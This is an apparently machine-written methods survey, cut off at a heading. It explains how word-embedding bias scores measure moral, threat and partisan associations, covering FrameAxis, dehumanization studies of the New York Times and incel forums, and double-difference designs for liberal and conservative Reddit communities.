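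Kwak and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *FrameAxis*. By default it uses 1,621 pairs of opposite adjectives from WordNet, a database of word meanings, but researchers can supply their own poles. It takes the cosine similarity c(w) of every word in a text with the dimension, then computes two numbers:

bias = sum of n(w) × c(w) / sum of n(w)

intensity = sum of n(w) × (c(w) − b)² / sum of n(w)

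Here n(w) is the number of times the word occurs in the text, and b is the average for the whole collection of texts. "Bias" in this formula means that a text leans toward one pole, not that it favours an in-group. Suppose b is 0 and half of a text's words score 0.3 while the other half score −0.3. The bias is 0, but the intensity is 0.09 because the text contains both praise and condemnation. A text whose words all score 0 also has a bias of 0, but its intensity is 0.

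Mokhberian and colleagues used these scores, among other features, to predict whether a headline came from a liberal or a conservative outlet. In headlines about immigration, scores closer to the positive end of general morality predicted a liberal outlet, while conservative outlets used more words like "bad" and "offensive". A headline that calls a border policy bad lowers the score just as much as one that calls immigrants bad, so this result doesn't show that conservative outlets judged immigrants to be immoral. A bias score for groups avoids some of this confusion because it uses the positions of the group words themselves.

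The topic of a text can also distort its score. In the GloVe vectors that Kwak and colleagues used, "food" has a cosine similarity of 0.43 with "savory" and 0.16 with "unsavory". Restaurant reviews mention food whether or not the reviewer enjoyed it, so Kwak and colleagues removed the word before scoring the reviews. They removed words such as "immigration" from political news for the same reason. A researcher studying group words can't discard this difference in similarity, because it is what the study measures. But in vectors trained on general web text, the difference reflects the web's associations rather than those of the community under study.

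### Words for danger but not for safety

In 2022 Virginia Choi, Snehesh Shrestha, Xinyue Pan and Michele Gelfand published a "threat dictionary" of 240 English words. In the University of Maryland's *UMD Graduate Students Create AI-Powered Tool to Extract Threatening Language*, Choi says that earlier researchers had experts draw up word lists, a "closed room process" that might not reflect how people really talk. Her team instead used embeddings of Twitter posts, Wikipedia articles and random web pages, and looked for words that clustered around the idea of threat in all three, so that the list would suit both formal and informal writing.

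The method finds words associated with threat as well as synonyms for it. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Threatening Language Can Be Contagious. This New Tool Tracks Its Spread* (2022) gives the example of "unrest", which often appears in descriptions of an impending civil war. Other entries include "attack", "crisis", "injury", "toxic" and "unstable".

To validate the list, the researchers counted its words in a century of American newspapers. Kay reports in *Fear and loathing* that threatening language became less common over the century but spiked during both world wars and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The researchers also studied 240,000 tweets. The list was one of the most useful features for identifying tweets explicitly about COVID-19, and in those tweets, threat words became more common as the pandemic escalated.

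This is good evidence that the list tracks dangerous times, but weaker evidence that it measures danger separately from unpleasantness. Wartime newspapers also report a lot of grief and hardship, so generally unpleasant words would probably become more frequent too. The tests also count words in texts, whereas a bias score measures how close a group's vector lies to the words, so a list can pass these tests and still work badly in a bias score.

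*The Grievance Dictionary* measures a different kind of threatening language. Its developers asked threat assessment experts what they would look for in a message to judge whether its writer would carry out a threat of violence. The developers then had other people suggest words, expanded the list by computer, and had annotators rate the candidates. A community that fears an out-group may use few of the words that a person planning an attack would use. Choi and colleagues' list covers the perception of danger, which is more relevant to intergroup bias because it is closer to what intergroup threat theory describes.

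A dimension needs two poles, but all the sample words from that list belong at the threat end, so the researcher has to supply the safe end. Rim and colleagues used a scale from threatening to safe, and the danger scale that Erk and Apidianaki cite used "safe", "harmless" and "calm" for its safe end. These choices are not interchangeable. "Harmless" describes something that can't hurt anyone, "calm" describes a mood, and words such as "secure" and "protect" often appear in articles about attacks. A group could move toward the "safe" pole because people discuss its role in national security.

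The 2009 moral dictionary lists safety words, including the stems of "safe", "secure" and "protect", as virtues of care. Its vices of care include "attack" and the stem of "violent". A researcher who used both lists to build a threat dimension would be measuring threat with moral words.

### Measuring closeness to one pole

A researcher can avoid the problem of the missing pole by measuring only how close a group lies to the threat words. In *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) used this kind of one-ended measure to study moral disgust in how the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. They took more than thirty disgust words and stems, including "sin" and "pervert", from the 2009 dictionary's vice list for sanctity. They averaged these words' vectors, giving common words more weight, and measured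 how far "gay", "homosexual" and other labels lay from the average. They chose vectors over word counts because disgust words are rare in the newspaper.

For each year they trained word2vec ten times and averaged the results. For comparison, they included "American" as a label for the newspaper's own in-group. They did not use "straight" or "heterosexual" because the newspaper used those words only in discussions of LGBTQ people.

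"American" lay farthest from the disgust words throughout. "Homosexual" was closer to them than "gay" in every year. "Gay" moved away from disgust over the three decades, while "homosexual" showed no significant change overall and moved slightly closer after 2000. The two words refer to much the same people but had very different connotations. By 2015 the nearest neighbours of "homosexual" included "pedophilia", "adultery" and "abhorrent", while those of "gay" included "couples", "marriage" and "equality".

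They found nearly the same pattern with words for vermin, such as "rats" and "cockroaches", though "homosexual" did not move significantly closer to or farther from vermin over time. Only three paragraphs in the coverage of LGBTQ people explicitly mentioned the comparison with vermin, and all three criticized it.

A measure with only one pole can confuse a topic with a judgement. LGBTQ labels moved away from disgust quickly in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Mendelsohn and colleagues attribute this to falling attention to AIDS, since the disgust list contains many words about disease. Even sympathetic coverage of the epidemic would have pulled the labels toward disgust.

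The two-dimensional map of "moral" and "immoral" shows how the second pole helps. The favoured in-group word, five steps east and twelve north, has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with "immoral". A word unrelated to ethics, at right angles to the whole map, has a similarity of 0. A measure that used only "immoral" would therefore place the in-group word closer to immorality than the unrelated word. The in-group word's similarity with "moral" is 0.97, so subtracting its similarity with "immoral" gives a score of 0.46, which is on the moral side.

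The two-ended measure cannot distinguish a group that people constantly discuss in moral terms, with praise and blame in balance, from a group that nobody discusses in moral terms, because both score 0. FrameAxis's intensity score distinguishes the two cases for texts. For group words, a researcher can report the similarity with each pole as well as the difference between them.

One-ended scores are also hard to compare. *The (moral) language of hate*, a study of in-group and out-group sentences in Nazi propaganda, standardizes the similarities within each moral foundation because their averages and spreads differ between foundations. Otherwise, a sentence could appear to be more about loyalty than care only because sentences in general lie closer to the loyalty words.

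Victims and attackers appear in the same sentences, so a group can lie near the threat words because other people endanger it. Adding a safe pole doesn't solve this problem. In 1999, LGBTQ labels lay close to unusually unpleasant words, which Mendelsohn and colleagues connect to coverage of Matthew Shepard, a gay student murdered in Wyoming. Words near "gay" that year included "homicidal" and "hatred". A researcher who finds an out-group at the threatening end should read some of the sentences before concluding that the community fears it.

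### The pole words of two partisan studies

Rim and colleagues' three dimensions run from moral to immoral, threatening to safe, and pleasant to unpleasant. By scoring the same words on all three, a researcher can check whether two communities differ specifically on morality or on every dimension.

Mamakos and colleagues built one moral dimension from these 18 pairs:

| Moral concern | Pairs |
|---|---|
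| General morality | moral–immoral, ethical–unethical, righteous–wicked |
| Care | care–neglect, peaceful–violent, empathetic–apathetic |
| Fairness | fair–unfair, unbiased–biased, justice–injustice |
| Loyalty | loyalty–treason, fidelity–infidelity, ally–enemy |
| Authority | comply–defy, respectful–disrespectful, lawful–unlawful |
| Sanctity | holy–unholy, clean–filthy, integrity–corruption |

Half of the pairs concern loyalty, authority or sanctity, which liberals tend to give less weight than conservatives do. Some pairs assume an answer to a moral question. A community that admires protest may use "defy" as praise, yet the word always counts toward the immoral pole. Computing the score separately for each moral concern would show whether a result depends on such pairs.

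To test the dimension, they scored the virtue and vice words of the 2009 dictionary in each of their eight embeddings. The average scores of the two lists differed by 2.09 to 2.41 standard deviations. WEAT's effect size cannot exceed 2, so these figures must be ordinary effect sizes. If both lists' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen virtue word scores above a randomly chosen vice word about 93% to 96% of the time. Part of this separation is built in, because some of the words that define the poles, such as "justice" and "treason", are also in the dictionary.

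They also compared the dimension with the extended dictionary. For each word, they averaged the five relevance ratings and made the average positive or negative to match the word's sentiment, leaving out words with mixed signs. Across the eight embeddings, these scores correlated with the words' positions on the moral dimension at 0.58 to 0.62. The narrow range is encouraging for comparisons between left-wing and right-wing users, because a dimension that worked much better for one side could create a false difference between them.

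Both tests show that the dimension separates good words from bad ones, but not that it measures morality rather than pleasantness. Virtue words are mostly pleasant and vice words mostly unpleasant, so a valence dimension would probably separate them well too. The extended dictionary's scores even take their sign from sentiment. A stronger test would check whether the moral dimension matches these scores better than a valence dimension does.

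Mamakos and colleagues built a valence dimension from WEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words. It correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.47 to 0.63, but they used it to check the quality of the embeddings, not to remove valence from morality.

Some of their scores suggest that the two are mixed. Each score gives a word's moral position in standard deviations from the average word. In right-wing users' comments on non-political forums, "spill" scored −1.28 and "hostel" scored 1.02. Spills are unpleasant, but calling one immoral makes little sense, and hostels aren't obviously virtuous. These are only two words from a noisy embedding, so they show that the moral scale can go wrong, but not how often.

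### Why opposites lie close together

Part of the difficulty is that models such as word2vec give opposites like "moral" and "immoral" similar vectors, because people use both words to describe the same things, such as decisions and people. Writers also put opposites side by side, as in "right and wrong" or "safe or dangerous", which makes the words around them even more alike.

The more similar the vectors of two opposites are, the more incidental differences in meaning contribute to the dimension between them. For instance, "righteous" is more religious than "fair", and "treason" is more legal than "loyalty". Averaging many pairs cancels these incidental differences if they point in different directions.

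It can't cancel an accidental difference that most pairs share. In the list of 18, eight of the immoral words are the moral word or a close relative with a negative prefix, such as "unethical" and "injustice". The only moral word with a negative prefix is "unbiased". Words with negative prefixes tend to be rarer, and rarity can also affect a word's vector, so the dimension may partly measure how common a word is.

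### Separating morality, threat and valence

The pole lists overlap in meaning before any calculation. "Peaceful" and "violent" express safety and danger at least as clearly as virtue and vice, and "ally" and "enemy" could serve equally well in a threat dimension. Two such pairs out of 18 are enough to matter. If all 18 differences had the same length and were at right angles to one another, so that no two pairs had anything in common, the average of all 18 would still have a cosine of 2 / √(18 × 2) = 0.33 with the average of those two. That is about five times the average cosine between SemAxis's axes.

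The simplest way to check whether two dimensions overlap is to compute the cosine between them. If the moral dimension M and the valence dimension V have a cosine of 0.6, then 0.6², or 36%, of M's squared length lies along V. This overlap may arise because the researcher chose pole words badly, or because the community dislikes what it considers immoral. Removing shared words like "peaceful" and recomputing the cosine would help distinguish these explanations.

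A researcher can go further and subtract the valence component from the moral dimension:

M′ = M − ((M · V) / (V · V)) V

The result, M′, is at right angles to V. There is no need to score every word again. If c is the cosine between M and V, and all projections are cosines, the new bias score follows from the old ones:

bias on M′ = (bias on M − c × bias on V) / √(1 − c²)

In two invented communities, c is 0.6 and the moral bias score is 0.10. The first has a valence bias score of 0.15, so its corrected moral score is (0.10 − 0.09) / 0.8, or about 0.01. Nearly all of its apparent moral bias was general liking and disliking. The second has a valence bias score of 0.05, so its corrected moral score is (0.10 − 0.03) / 0.8, or about 0.09.

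How well the correction works depends on the valence words. WEAT's lists also contain words for honesty and violence, so subtracting a dimension built from them removes some morality and some threat along with the valence. A list of words such as "rainbow" and "stink" would be safer.

Even with perfect words, subtracting valence can remove too much. If people dislike a group because they think it immoral, their moral judgement contributes to the valence score, and the formula removes it. A corrected score near zero therefore shows only that the moral scale adds little to what the valence scale already measured. The community may still think the group immoral.

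Subtraction can also remove too little, because it takes out only one direction and pleasantness may affect others. Kwak and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg, who found in 2019 that methods for removing bias from embeddings don't remove it completely. Two dimensions at right angles can still give correlated scores, because real word vectors bunch together in some directions. To remove the correlation, a researcher can predict each word's moral score from its valence score across the vocabulary, then keep the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

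The same approach can test whether morality and threat overlap beyond their shared valence. Let S be the dimension running from danger to safety. After removing V from both M and S, the cosine between what remains is

(cos(M, S) − cos(M, V) × cos(S, V)) / √((1 − cos(M, V)²)(1 − cos(S, V)²))

If M and S have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 with valence, removing valence from both lowers their cosine to 0.29. Much of the original overlap came from valence, but some remains. Intergroup threat theory gives reason to expect this remaining overlap, since symbolic threats concern a group's values.

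The scores also need to be compared with human ratings, because geometry can't establish what a dimension means. The most informative words are those that should score differently on the different scales, such as "avalanche" (dangerous), "perjury" (immoral) and "mildew" (merely unpleasant). If all three score about equally low on morality, the moral dimension is mostly measuring valence. A proper test would use ratings of morality, danger and pleasantness for a few hundred such words. Each dimension should match its own ratings better than it matches the other two sets.

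Dimensions that work for ordinary words may not work for group words, and ratings of group words reflect the raters' own prejudices. Mendelsohn and colleagues used a valence lexicon that scores words from 0 to 1 based on people's judgements. It gives "heterosexual" 0.561, "gay" 0.388 and "homosexual" 0.333. Mendelsohn and colleagues removed the LGBTQ terms from the lexicon before calculating the valence of paragraphs, so that they would not attribute the raters' prejudices to the newspaper.

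## Separate models for opposing communities, 2020 to 2026

Text from the whole web has no single in-group, so researchers who want to measure intergroup bias train a separate model on each community's text and check whether the favoured group changes with the community. A second meaning of "liberal" might explain why a model trained on liberals' text places liberals nearer to "moral" than conservatives are, but it can't explain why a model trained on conservatives' text places conservatives nearer.

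### The double difference

The comparison starts with the same score in both models: the mean projection of the words for the left minus the mean projection of the words for the right. The double difference subtracts the result in the right's model from the result in the left's:

double difference = (left − right in the left's model) − (left − right in the right's model)

Here is an invented example on the moral dimension:

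| Model | Left words | Right words | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left's | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The right's | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The double difference is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. Left words score higher than right words in both models, perhaps because "liberal" can also mean generous, but the gap is smaller in the right's model. Without the left's model for comparison, someone would conclude from the right's model that right-wing writers think better of the left than of themselves.

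A little algebra shows what cancels. Let c be the gap between left words and right words on which both communities agree. Let f_L be the extra lead that the left's text gives the left, and f_R the extra lead that the right's text gives the right. Then

left − right in the left's model = c + f_L

left − right in the right's model = c − f_R

double difference = f_L + f_R

The double difference removes the agreed gap c and anything that raises all group words in one model by the same amount, such as a generally approving tone. It equals the sum of the two communities' bias scores (in-group minus out-group), which in the example are 0.08 and −0.02.

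The formula gives the total favouritism but doesn't divide it between the sides, because there are three unknowns and the two models supply only two gaps. The gaps in the example could come from an agreed gap of 0.05 with each side favouring itself by 0.03, or equally from an agreed gap of 0.02 with the left favouring itself by 0.06 and the right not at all. Text by people outside the contest could supply an estimate of the agreed gap, c, if a researcher can find writers who really are outside it.

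For subtraction to cancel the agreed gap, both models must also have the same scale. Suppose two communities agree completely, and the gap between the groups is 0.20 in one model. The other model was trained on less text, so its vectors are noisier and the same gap comes out as 0.10. The double difference is then 0.10 even though there is no favouritism. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing groups in which neither community has a stake, such as nurses and burglars. If the gap between them is twice as large in one model as in the other, the scales probably differ.

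A separate check is needed to estimate how large a double difference can arise by chance. A researcher can split one community's users at random into two halves, train a model on each half, compute the double difference between the two models, and repeat this for many splits. The true value is zero, so any nonzero result is due to chance.

### Separate, linked and shared models

Separately trained embeddings start from different random numbers, so the numbers in the left's vector for "democrat" can't be compared directly with those in the right's. The double difference avoids this problem because each projection compares a group word with pole words from the same model, and only the resulting scores are compared between models.

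Comparing a word's vectors from two separate models directly requires a common space. *Dialectograms* (2023) makes this comparison for the Reddit forums r/Republican and r/Democrats. It finds the direction in which a word's use differs between the communities, then projects other words onto that direction to see which associations are typical of each side. Ranking words only by the cosine distance between their two vectors tends to pick out rare words and words with several meanings. Its projection method can reveal differences that researchers didn't anticipate when choosing pole words, but it doesn't by itself show which group a community favours.

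*Analyzing Political Discourse on Discord during the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2025) uses a separate word2vec model for each phase of the campaign and each side, Democratic- or Republican-aligned servers (communities on the chat service Discord). Dividing the text this finely leaves less for each model to learn from, so the researchers started training from a neutral model that already had usable vectors. They then compared candidates, parties and terms such as "feminism" with positive words like "good" and "important" and negative words like "bad" and "terrible". The common starting point makes the vectors less random, but it can also hide disagreement, since a word that a community seldom uses stays close to its neutral position.

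*Probabilistic Embeddings with Laplacian Graph Priors* (2022) builds a similar compromise into training. Applied to speeches in the US Congress, its method gives each word one vector per party and period, and links related vectors in a graph. During training, a penalty grows with the squared distance between linked vectors, so the parties' vectors for a word move apart only if the speeches provide enough evidence. Without the penalty, the model's list of partisan words included many rare words of little interest. With it, "Reagan" stood out as polarizing in the early 2000s and "Obama" in 2010 and 2011.

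With a contextual model, researchers can use one model for every community. *Modeling Ideological Salience and Framing in Polarized Online Groups* (2021) takes BERT's vectors for a word in each subreddit's comments and projects them onto a dimension running from sanctity to degradation. In comments from 2019, "mainstream" was closer to degradation in right-wing subreddits. The study analyzes word frequency separately and finds that "fascist" is typical of left-wing subreddits. Separating frequency from framing is useful for bias scores because a community can mention a group constantly without describing it more negatively than others do. BERT's vectors also contain associations from its original training, but both communities' vectors share them, so the double difference removes much of their effect.

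*How Polarized are Online Conversations about Childhood?* compares the differences between the parties' embeddings with the differences between men's and women's. This gives an everyday standard for judging whether a partisan gap is large, which the designs above lack, and it is easier to interpret than a cosine value alone.

### Which words stand for the groups

Every version of the design needs words for the two groups, and there are several kinds to choose from.

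| Group words | Examples | What they capture | What else they bring in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels | "democrats", "conservatives" | The group as a category | Other senses of the word, news about the party |
| Ordinary people's names | First names common in one ethnic group | Members of the group whom nobody has labelled | Age, social class, celebrities with the same name |
| Leaders | "obama", "mcconnell" | The people who represent the group in public | Scandals, wars, the duties of an office |
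| Nicknames and slurs | "libs", "repubs" | Open contempt or familiarity | The choice to insult, uneven use by the two sides |
| Pronouns | "we", "they" | Whichever group the writer has in mind | Families, companies, objects, grammar |

Researchers often combine several kinds of group words. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* uses the 100 most famous Democratic and Republican politicians according to the polling company YouGov, every member of Congress from the two parties, and identity terms such as "left-wing" and "far-right". The study counts these words in posts to test whether mentions of the out-group predict sharing. A long list of names helps with counting because it catches more mentions, but in an embedding, each name also adds associations specific to that person to the group's average.

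Mamakos and colleagues made a list of partisan words to test their partisan dimension. They took the 100 nearest neighbours of "democrat", "republican" and the two plurals in each of two existing embeddings, which gave 327 different words. Seven students marked each word as associated with Democrats, Republicans or neither, and at least five agreed on 54 Democratic words and 57 Republican ones. The Democratic list includes "obama", "dems", "feminist", "hipster", "massachusetts" and the German party "spd", and the Republican list includes "bush", "catholic", "iowa", "newt" and India's "bjp".

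These lists worked well for their purpose, since the partisan dimension separated them by more than two standard deviations in all eight of the study's embeddings. They would work less well as group words in a bias score because the Democratic list contains "gore", which in lower-case text can mean either a former vice-president or spilled blood. That word could make Democrats look more dangerous on a threat dimension in both communities' models. The double difference would remove the error if both communities used the word in its two senses equally often, but not if one used the violent sense more, for example because it discussed horror films more often.

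Leaders pose a similar problem. When both sides write about a president's scandal, whatever they say in common cancels out of the score. But if one side's media cover the scandal every day and the other's hardly mention it, the difference in attention remains. A community can also dislike its own leader while remaining loyal to its party.

Writers choose nicknames for their tone. A conservative may write "liberals" in a neutral sentence and "libs" in a mocking one, so "libs" scores worse than "liberals" even though both refer to the same people. Adding "libs" to the list of group words therefore raises the measured bias. Leaving nicknames out can understate the bias, because a community that mostly uses the nickname keeps the ordinary label for its milder remarks. The most informative approach is to score labels and nicknames separately and report both.

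Pronouns seem to solve the problem of finding equivalent words, because "we" refers to the in-group whoever is writing. But they change the algebra. Let q be the gap between "we" and "they" that is common to all English text. It includes grammar, since in most large collections of English a verb directly follows "we" more often than it follows "they". The two bias scores are then

we − they in the left's text = q + f_L

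we − they in the right's text = q + f_R

Subtracting them leaves f_L − f_R, the difference in favouritism, which researchers can't get from party labels. Adding them gives the total favouritism plus 2q. In principle, researchers could therefore combine labels and pronouns to work out how much each side favours itself. But "we" in a political forum can mean the party, the country, the forum's members or the writer's family. The calculation works only if both communities use the pronouns for their own side about equally often, which researchers would have to check by reading a sample of sentences.

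### Large agreement and small differences

Rim and colleagues applied the method to 294,476,146 Reddit comments and 6,749,781 news articles. They used embeddings of liberal and conservative text to look for affective polarization, the tendency of partisans to like their own side and dislike the other. They then scored words on seven political topics for morality, threat and valence.

Liberal and conservative sources differed slightly but systematically in the moral associations of these words, both on Reddit and in the news, so the pattern is unlikely to come from Reddit's slang or newspaper editing. The two sides' moral associations had an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the remaining differences were consistent enough for a classifier to tell liberal from conservative sources with more than 85% accuracy.

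Those two results are compatible, because liberals and conservatives largely agree about which words are more moral than others and differ by small shifts around that common order. Suppose a word's moral score in each community is the sum of a part that both communities share and a part specific to that community. A correlation of 0.96 then means that the specific part varies about a fifth as much as the shared part, measured in standard deviations, and some of that variation is noise from training.

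A classifier can be accurate even when each word shifts only slightly, because it combines many words. If liberal and conservative sources differed on one word by a fifth of the standard deviation among sources with the same leaning, the best guess of a source's side from that word would be right 54% of the time. With a hundred such words, each varying independently of the others, the best guess would be right 84% of the time. High accuracy therefore shows that the difference is reliable, but it is a poor measure of how large the difference is.

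The correlation of 0.96 also concerns issues, and people may agree more about abortion or immigration than about each other. A manuscript by the same three researchers and J. C. Jackson, which Rim listed as in revision in September 2024, states in its title that American partisans are more affectively polarized over partisan identities than over political issues. If so, the agreement on topic words overstates how far the two sides agree about Democrats and Republicans. That would also fit the distinction psychologists draw between disagreeing with a policy and disliking its supporters.

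Topic words can't replace group words in the double difference. "Immigration" belongs to neither side, so a researcher can compare its position between the communities but has no second group to subtract. If every word in the conservative model lay slightly nearer the moral pole, "immigration" would appear to have a better reputation among conservatives. A rank correlation avoids this mistake because moving every word by the same amount doesn't change their order.

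### Partisans among friends and in mixed company

Mamakos and colleagues asked whether people moralize politics less when political opponents may be reading. To answer this, they needed text by the same people in both partisan and mixed subreddits. Using a measure of how far each subreddit's users lean left or right, they classified 291 subreddits as left-wing and 176 as right-wing because these lay at least two standard deviations from the centre. They classified another 2,078 as mixed because these lay within a quarter of a standard deviation of the centre and had no political subject.

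The researchers classified users as left-wing if they had at least ten comments in left-wing subreddits, at least ten in mixed subreddits and none in right-wing subreddits. They applied the same rule in reverse to identify right-wing users. After removing moderators and accounts with "bot" in their names, they had 671,979 left-wing and 430,148 right-wing users. About 83% of the comments were from after 2016.

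The rule relies on the assumption that people's choice of subreddits reflects their politics. *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context* (Dolan, 2025) notes that this may not always hold. The left-wing subreddits include r/vegetarian and the right-wing ones include r/Hunting, so someone who discusses recipes in r/vegetarian and songs in r/Music can count as left-wing without ever mentioning a party. Only about 18% of the left-wing users and 29% of the right-wing users had a sampled comment in an explicitly political subreddit on their own side. The groups therefore resemble cultural communities more than sets of party members.

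Mamakos and colleagues trained four word2vec models, one for each side in each setting, with 300 numbers per vector. They dropped any word that occurred fewer than 500 times in a corpus. They also changed how the program draws the random words that it contrasts with a word's real neighbours. Word2vec normally draws a word with a probability proportional to its frequency raised to the power 0.75, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is drawn 1,000 times as often. They used a power of −0.5 instead, so the more common word is drawn only a hundredth as often. This change improved results on seven standard tests of word similarity.

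The partisan dimension runs from left to right. It came from six pairs: "republican" and "democrat", "conservative" and "liberal", the plurals of these four words, "conservatism" and "liberalism", and "right-wing" and "left-wing". (Five less formal pairs, such as "righty" and "lefty", were too rare in at least one corpus.) The study then correlated every word's position on this dimension with its position on the moral one:

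| Users | Own side's subreddits | Mixed company |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Right-wing | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The correlation is negative when left-leaning words tend to score as more moral, and positive when right-leaning words do. Its sign changes with the community in both settings, as expected from intergroup bias. In the left-leaning community the correlation is equally strong in both settings, but in the right-leaning community it is much weaker when the audience is mixed.

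To estimate how much these figures depend on which people were in the sample, the researchers resampled users rather than comments. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew as many users as the original group had, with replacement, and included a user's comments from both settings each time that user was drawn. They then retrained the models, 4,000 in total for the left and right together, and recomputed the correlations. Keeping each person's two sets of comments together matters because a writer's habits appear in both.

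The right's correlation was higher among copartisans than in mixed company in all 1,000 rounds. For the left, the difference between the two settings had one sign in 802 rounds and the opposite sign in 198, so the study reports no significant difference (a two-sided p-value of about 0.40). The weak correlation of 0.12 is less certain than the others because it was negative in 23 rounds, which gives a p-value just under 0.05.

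A second analysis split each side's own subreddits into political and nonpolitical ones. With the sign reversed for the left, the correlations for left-wing users were 0.26 in political subreddits and 0.24 in nonpolitical ones, and those for right-wing users were 0.43 and 0.23. The right's higher correlation among copartisans therefore comes from political subreddits such as r/Conservative, since the two sides' correlations are nearly equal in nonpolitical ones such as r/Hunting.

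The finding that right-wing users adapt to their audience is stronger than the finding that they moralize more than left-wing users among copartisans. Words associated with the right might lie somewhat nearer "moral" in everyone's text, for instance because the moral poles include "holy" and "unholy" and people associate religion with the right. If this shared association contributed 0.08 to every correlation, the left's and right's own contributions among copartisans would both be 0.32, and neither side would moralize more than the other. The fall on the right from 0.40 to 0.12 would still be 0.28, as long as the shared association was the same in both settings. This calculation uses the algebra of the double difference and is only a rough guide, because correlations don't add up as neatly as mean projections do.

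Noise could also weaken a correlation, and Mamakos and colleagues suggest that the partisan dimension may have been noisier for the right. The words that right-wing users in mixed company most associated with the left included "arts", "zoo", "utopia" and "waterloo", and had an average moral score of 0.21, close to neutral. Left-wing users' words for the right included "evangelical", "anti-science", "homophobic" and "abusive", with an average of −1.35. But the paper's own validation is evidence against noise as the whole explanation. Between copartisan and mixed settings, the separation of Democratic from Republican words fell from 3.14 to 2.08 standard deviations on the right and almost as much on the left, from 3.08 to 2.23, yet the left's correlation didn't weaken.

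Besides self-censorship, the researchers consider whether conservatives are more inclined to follow a forum's rules, including rules against politics. Liberals might also carry their partisan identity into more areas of life. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How the correlation differs from a bias score

The correlation and a bias score built on party labels use the same two dimensions, but they measure different things. Let P be the partisan dimension and M the moral dimension. Because the party labels have length one, P is the average vector of the right's labels minus the average vector of the left's. The gap between the labels on the moral dimension is therefore

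right − left = (P · M) / ‖M‖ = ‖P‖ × cos(P, M)

So the bias score depends only on the length of P and the angle between the two dimensions. No other words enter the calculation.

The correlation depends on how all the words in the vocabulary are spread out as well. Writing C for the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the word vectors vary together, it is

correlation = PᵀCM / √((PᵀCP)(MᵀCM))

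If the words varied equally in every direction, the correlation across the vocabulary would reduce to cos(P, M) and differ from the bias score only by the factor ‖P‖. But real vocabularies vary more in some directions than in others. For example, words on a two-dimensional map might spread twice as far east–west as north–south, with the two coordinates uncorrelated. If the partisan dimension points north-east and the moral dimension points south-east, they are at right angles, so the party labels score the same on morality and the bias score is zero. However, words far to the east score high on both dimensions and words far to the west score low on both, so the correlation across the vocabulary is 0.6.

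In a real embedding, the wide direction might be a general contrast between pleasant and unpleasant words, or between religious and technical ones. The correlation would reflect any such contrast that both dimensions share. It therefore measures the moral associations of partisan vocabulary as a whole, including words like "church" that name neither party. A community could write politely about the rival party and still produce a strong correlation if it used words such as "homophobic" mostly when discussing that party's supporters.

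The broader measure draws on thousands of words, so one ambiguous label affects it less. Limiting the four models to their shared words changed the correlations by at most 0.03. Using the words' ranks instead of their scores also gave similar correlations (−0.22, −0.23, 0.38 and 0.11). But partisanship accounts for only 16% of the variation in words' moral positions at the strongest correlation, 0.40, and about 1% at the weakest. Since the models already contain the party labels, researchers could report an ordinary bias score beside the correlation with almost no extra work.

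### A community without an opposite number

Democrats and Republicans suit the double difference because each is the other's out-group. Many hostile communities have no such counterpart. Incels ("involuntary celibates") are an online subculture of mostly men who blame women for their lack of romantic relationships. No equivalent community of women defines itself by opposition to incels, so there is no second model in which the two groups swap roles.

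In *A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse* (2026), Baes, Raszewski and colleagues compared words for women and men in 10.3 million posts from incel forums between 2018 and 2024. They extended the framework that Mendelsohn and colleagues had applied to the *New York Times*. The extended framework has five parts: negative evaluation, moral disgust, likeness to animals, denial that people have minds, and denial that they act by their own choice.

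They measured moral disgust by how close group terms were to the average of 46 impurity words, much as the earlier study had, but with a separate contextual embedding space for each year. They did the same with animal names. To measure negative evaluation, they averaged people's valence ratings for the words within five places of each group term. They also used a dictionary that records whether each verb implies that the writer has a good or bad opinion of its subject or object.

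Women's terms scored slightly higher than men's on overall dehumanization, a statistically significant difference. No single part of the framework showed a reliable difference, and the pattern stayed stable over time. A combined difference can be detectable even if its parts are not, because small gaps in the same direction add up while random errors partly cancel. Some of the parts also rest on little data. The verb measure used at most 200 subject–verb–object combinations per group each year, or 1,400 per group across all seven years.

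Words for both groups appeared in negative and dehumanizing contexts, so the near-equality does not mean that the forums are mild about women. Baes and colleagues cite Bogetić and colleagues' study of dehumanizing metaphors on one incel forum, which found that 52% of the metaphors were about women, 27% about incels themselves and 21% about other men. Self-contempt is part of how incels describe their situation, so the usual assumption that a community praises its in-group does not hold here.

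"Men" is also a poor label for the in-group, because incels set themselves apart from men who succeed with women. A list of masculine terms therefore covers both the community and one of its rivals. A bias score for "men" minus "women" could be close to zero because incels despise both groups, or because their contempt for other men offsets some sympathy for themselves. Scoring words for incels separately from words for other men would help distinguish these explanations.

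A researcher could still build a second difference by comparing the forums with general text. Baes and colleagues had BERT complete a sentence about what women deserve, before and after further training on incel posts. The original model completed it with "happy" and "protected", and the retrained model completed it with "raped" and "killed". One sentence about women can't establish a difference between women and men, but it shows how far the forums depart from BERT's original training text.

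The double difference could miss that departure. Suppose that words for women have a similarity of 0.10 with disgust in general text and 0.30 in the forums, while words for men have similarities of 0.09 and 0.29. The gap between women and men is 0.01 in both, so the double difference is zero, even though both similarities are much higher in the forums. Comparing raw similarities across models isn't reliable either, since two models may place all words at different distances from one another. A researcher would need to measure how much nearer to disgust the words for both women and men lie than reference words in the same model, such as words for occupations.

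## Word lists that differ between corpora, 2018 to 2026

The double difference requires the same group words and pole words in both models, but some are often missing from one. One community may have a nickname that the other never uses, or a word may be too rare in the smaller corpus to get a usable vector. The researcher then has to score the corpora with different lists or drop words, and either choice can change the result.

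### How the lists come to differ

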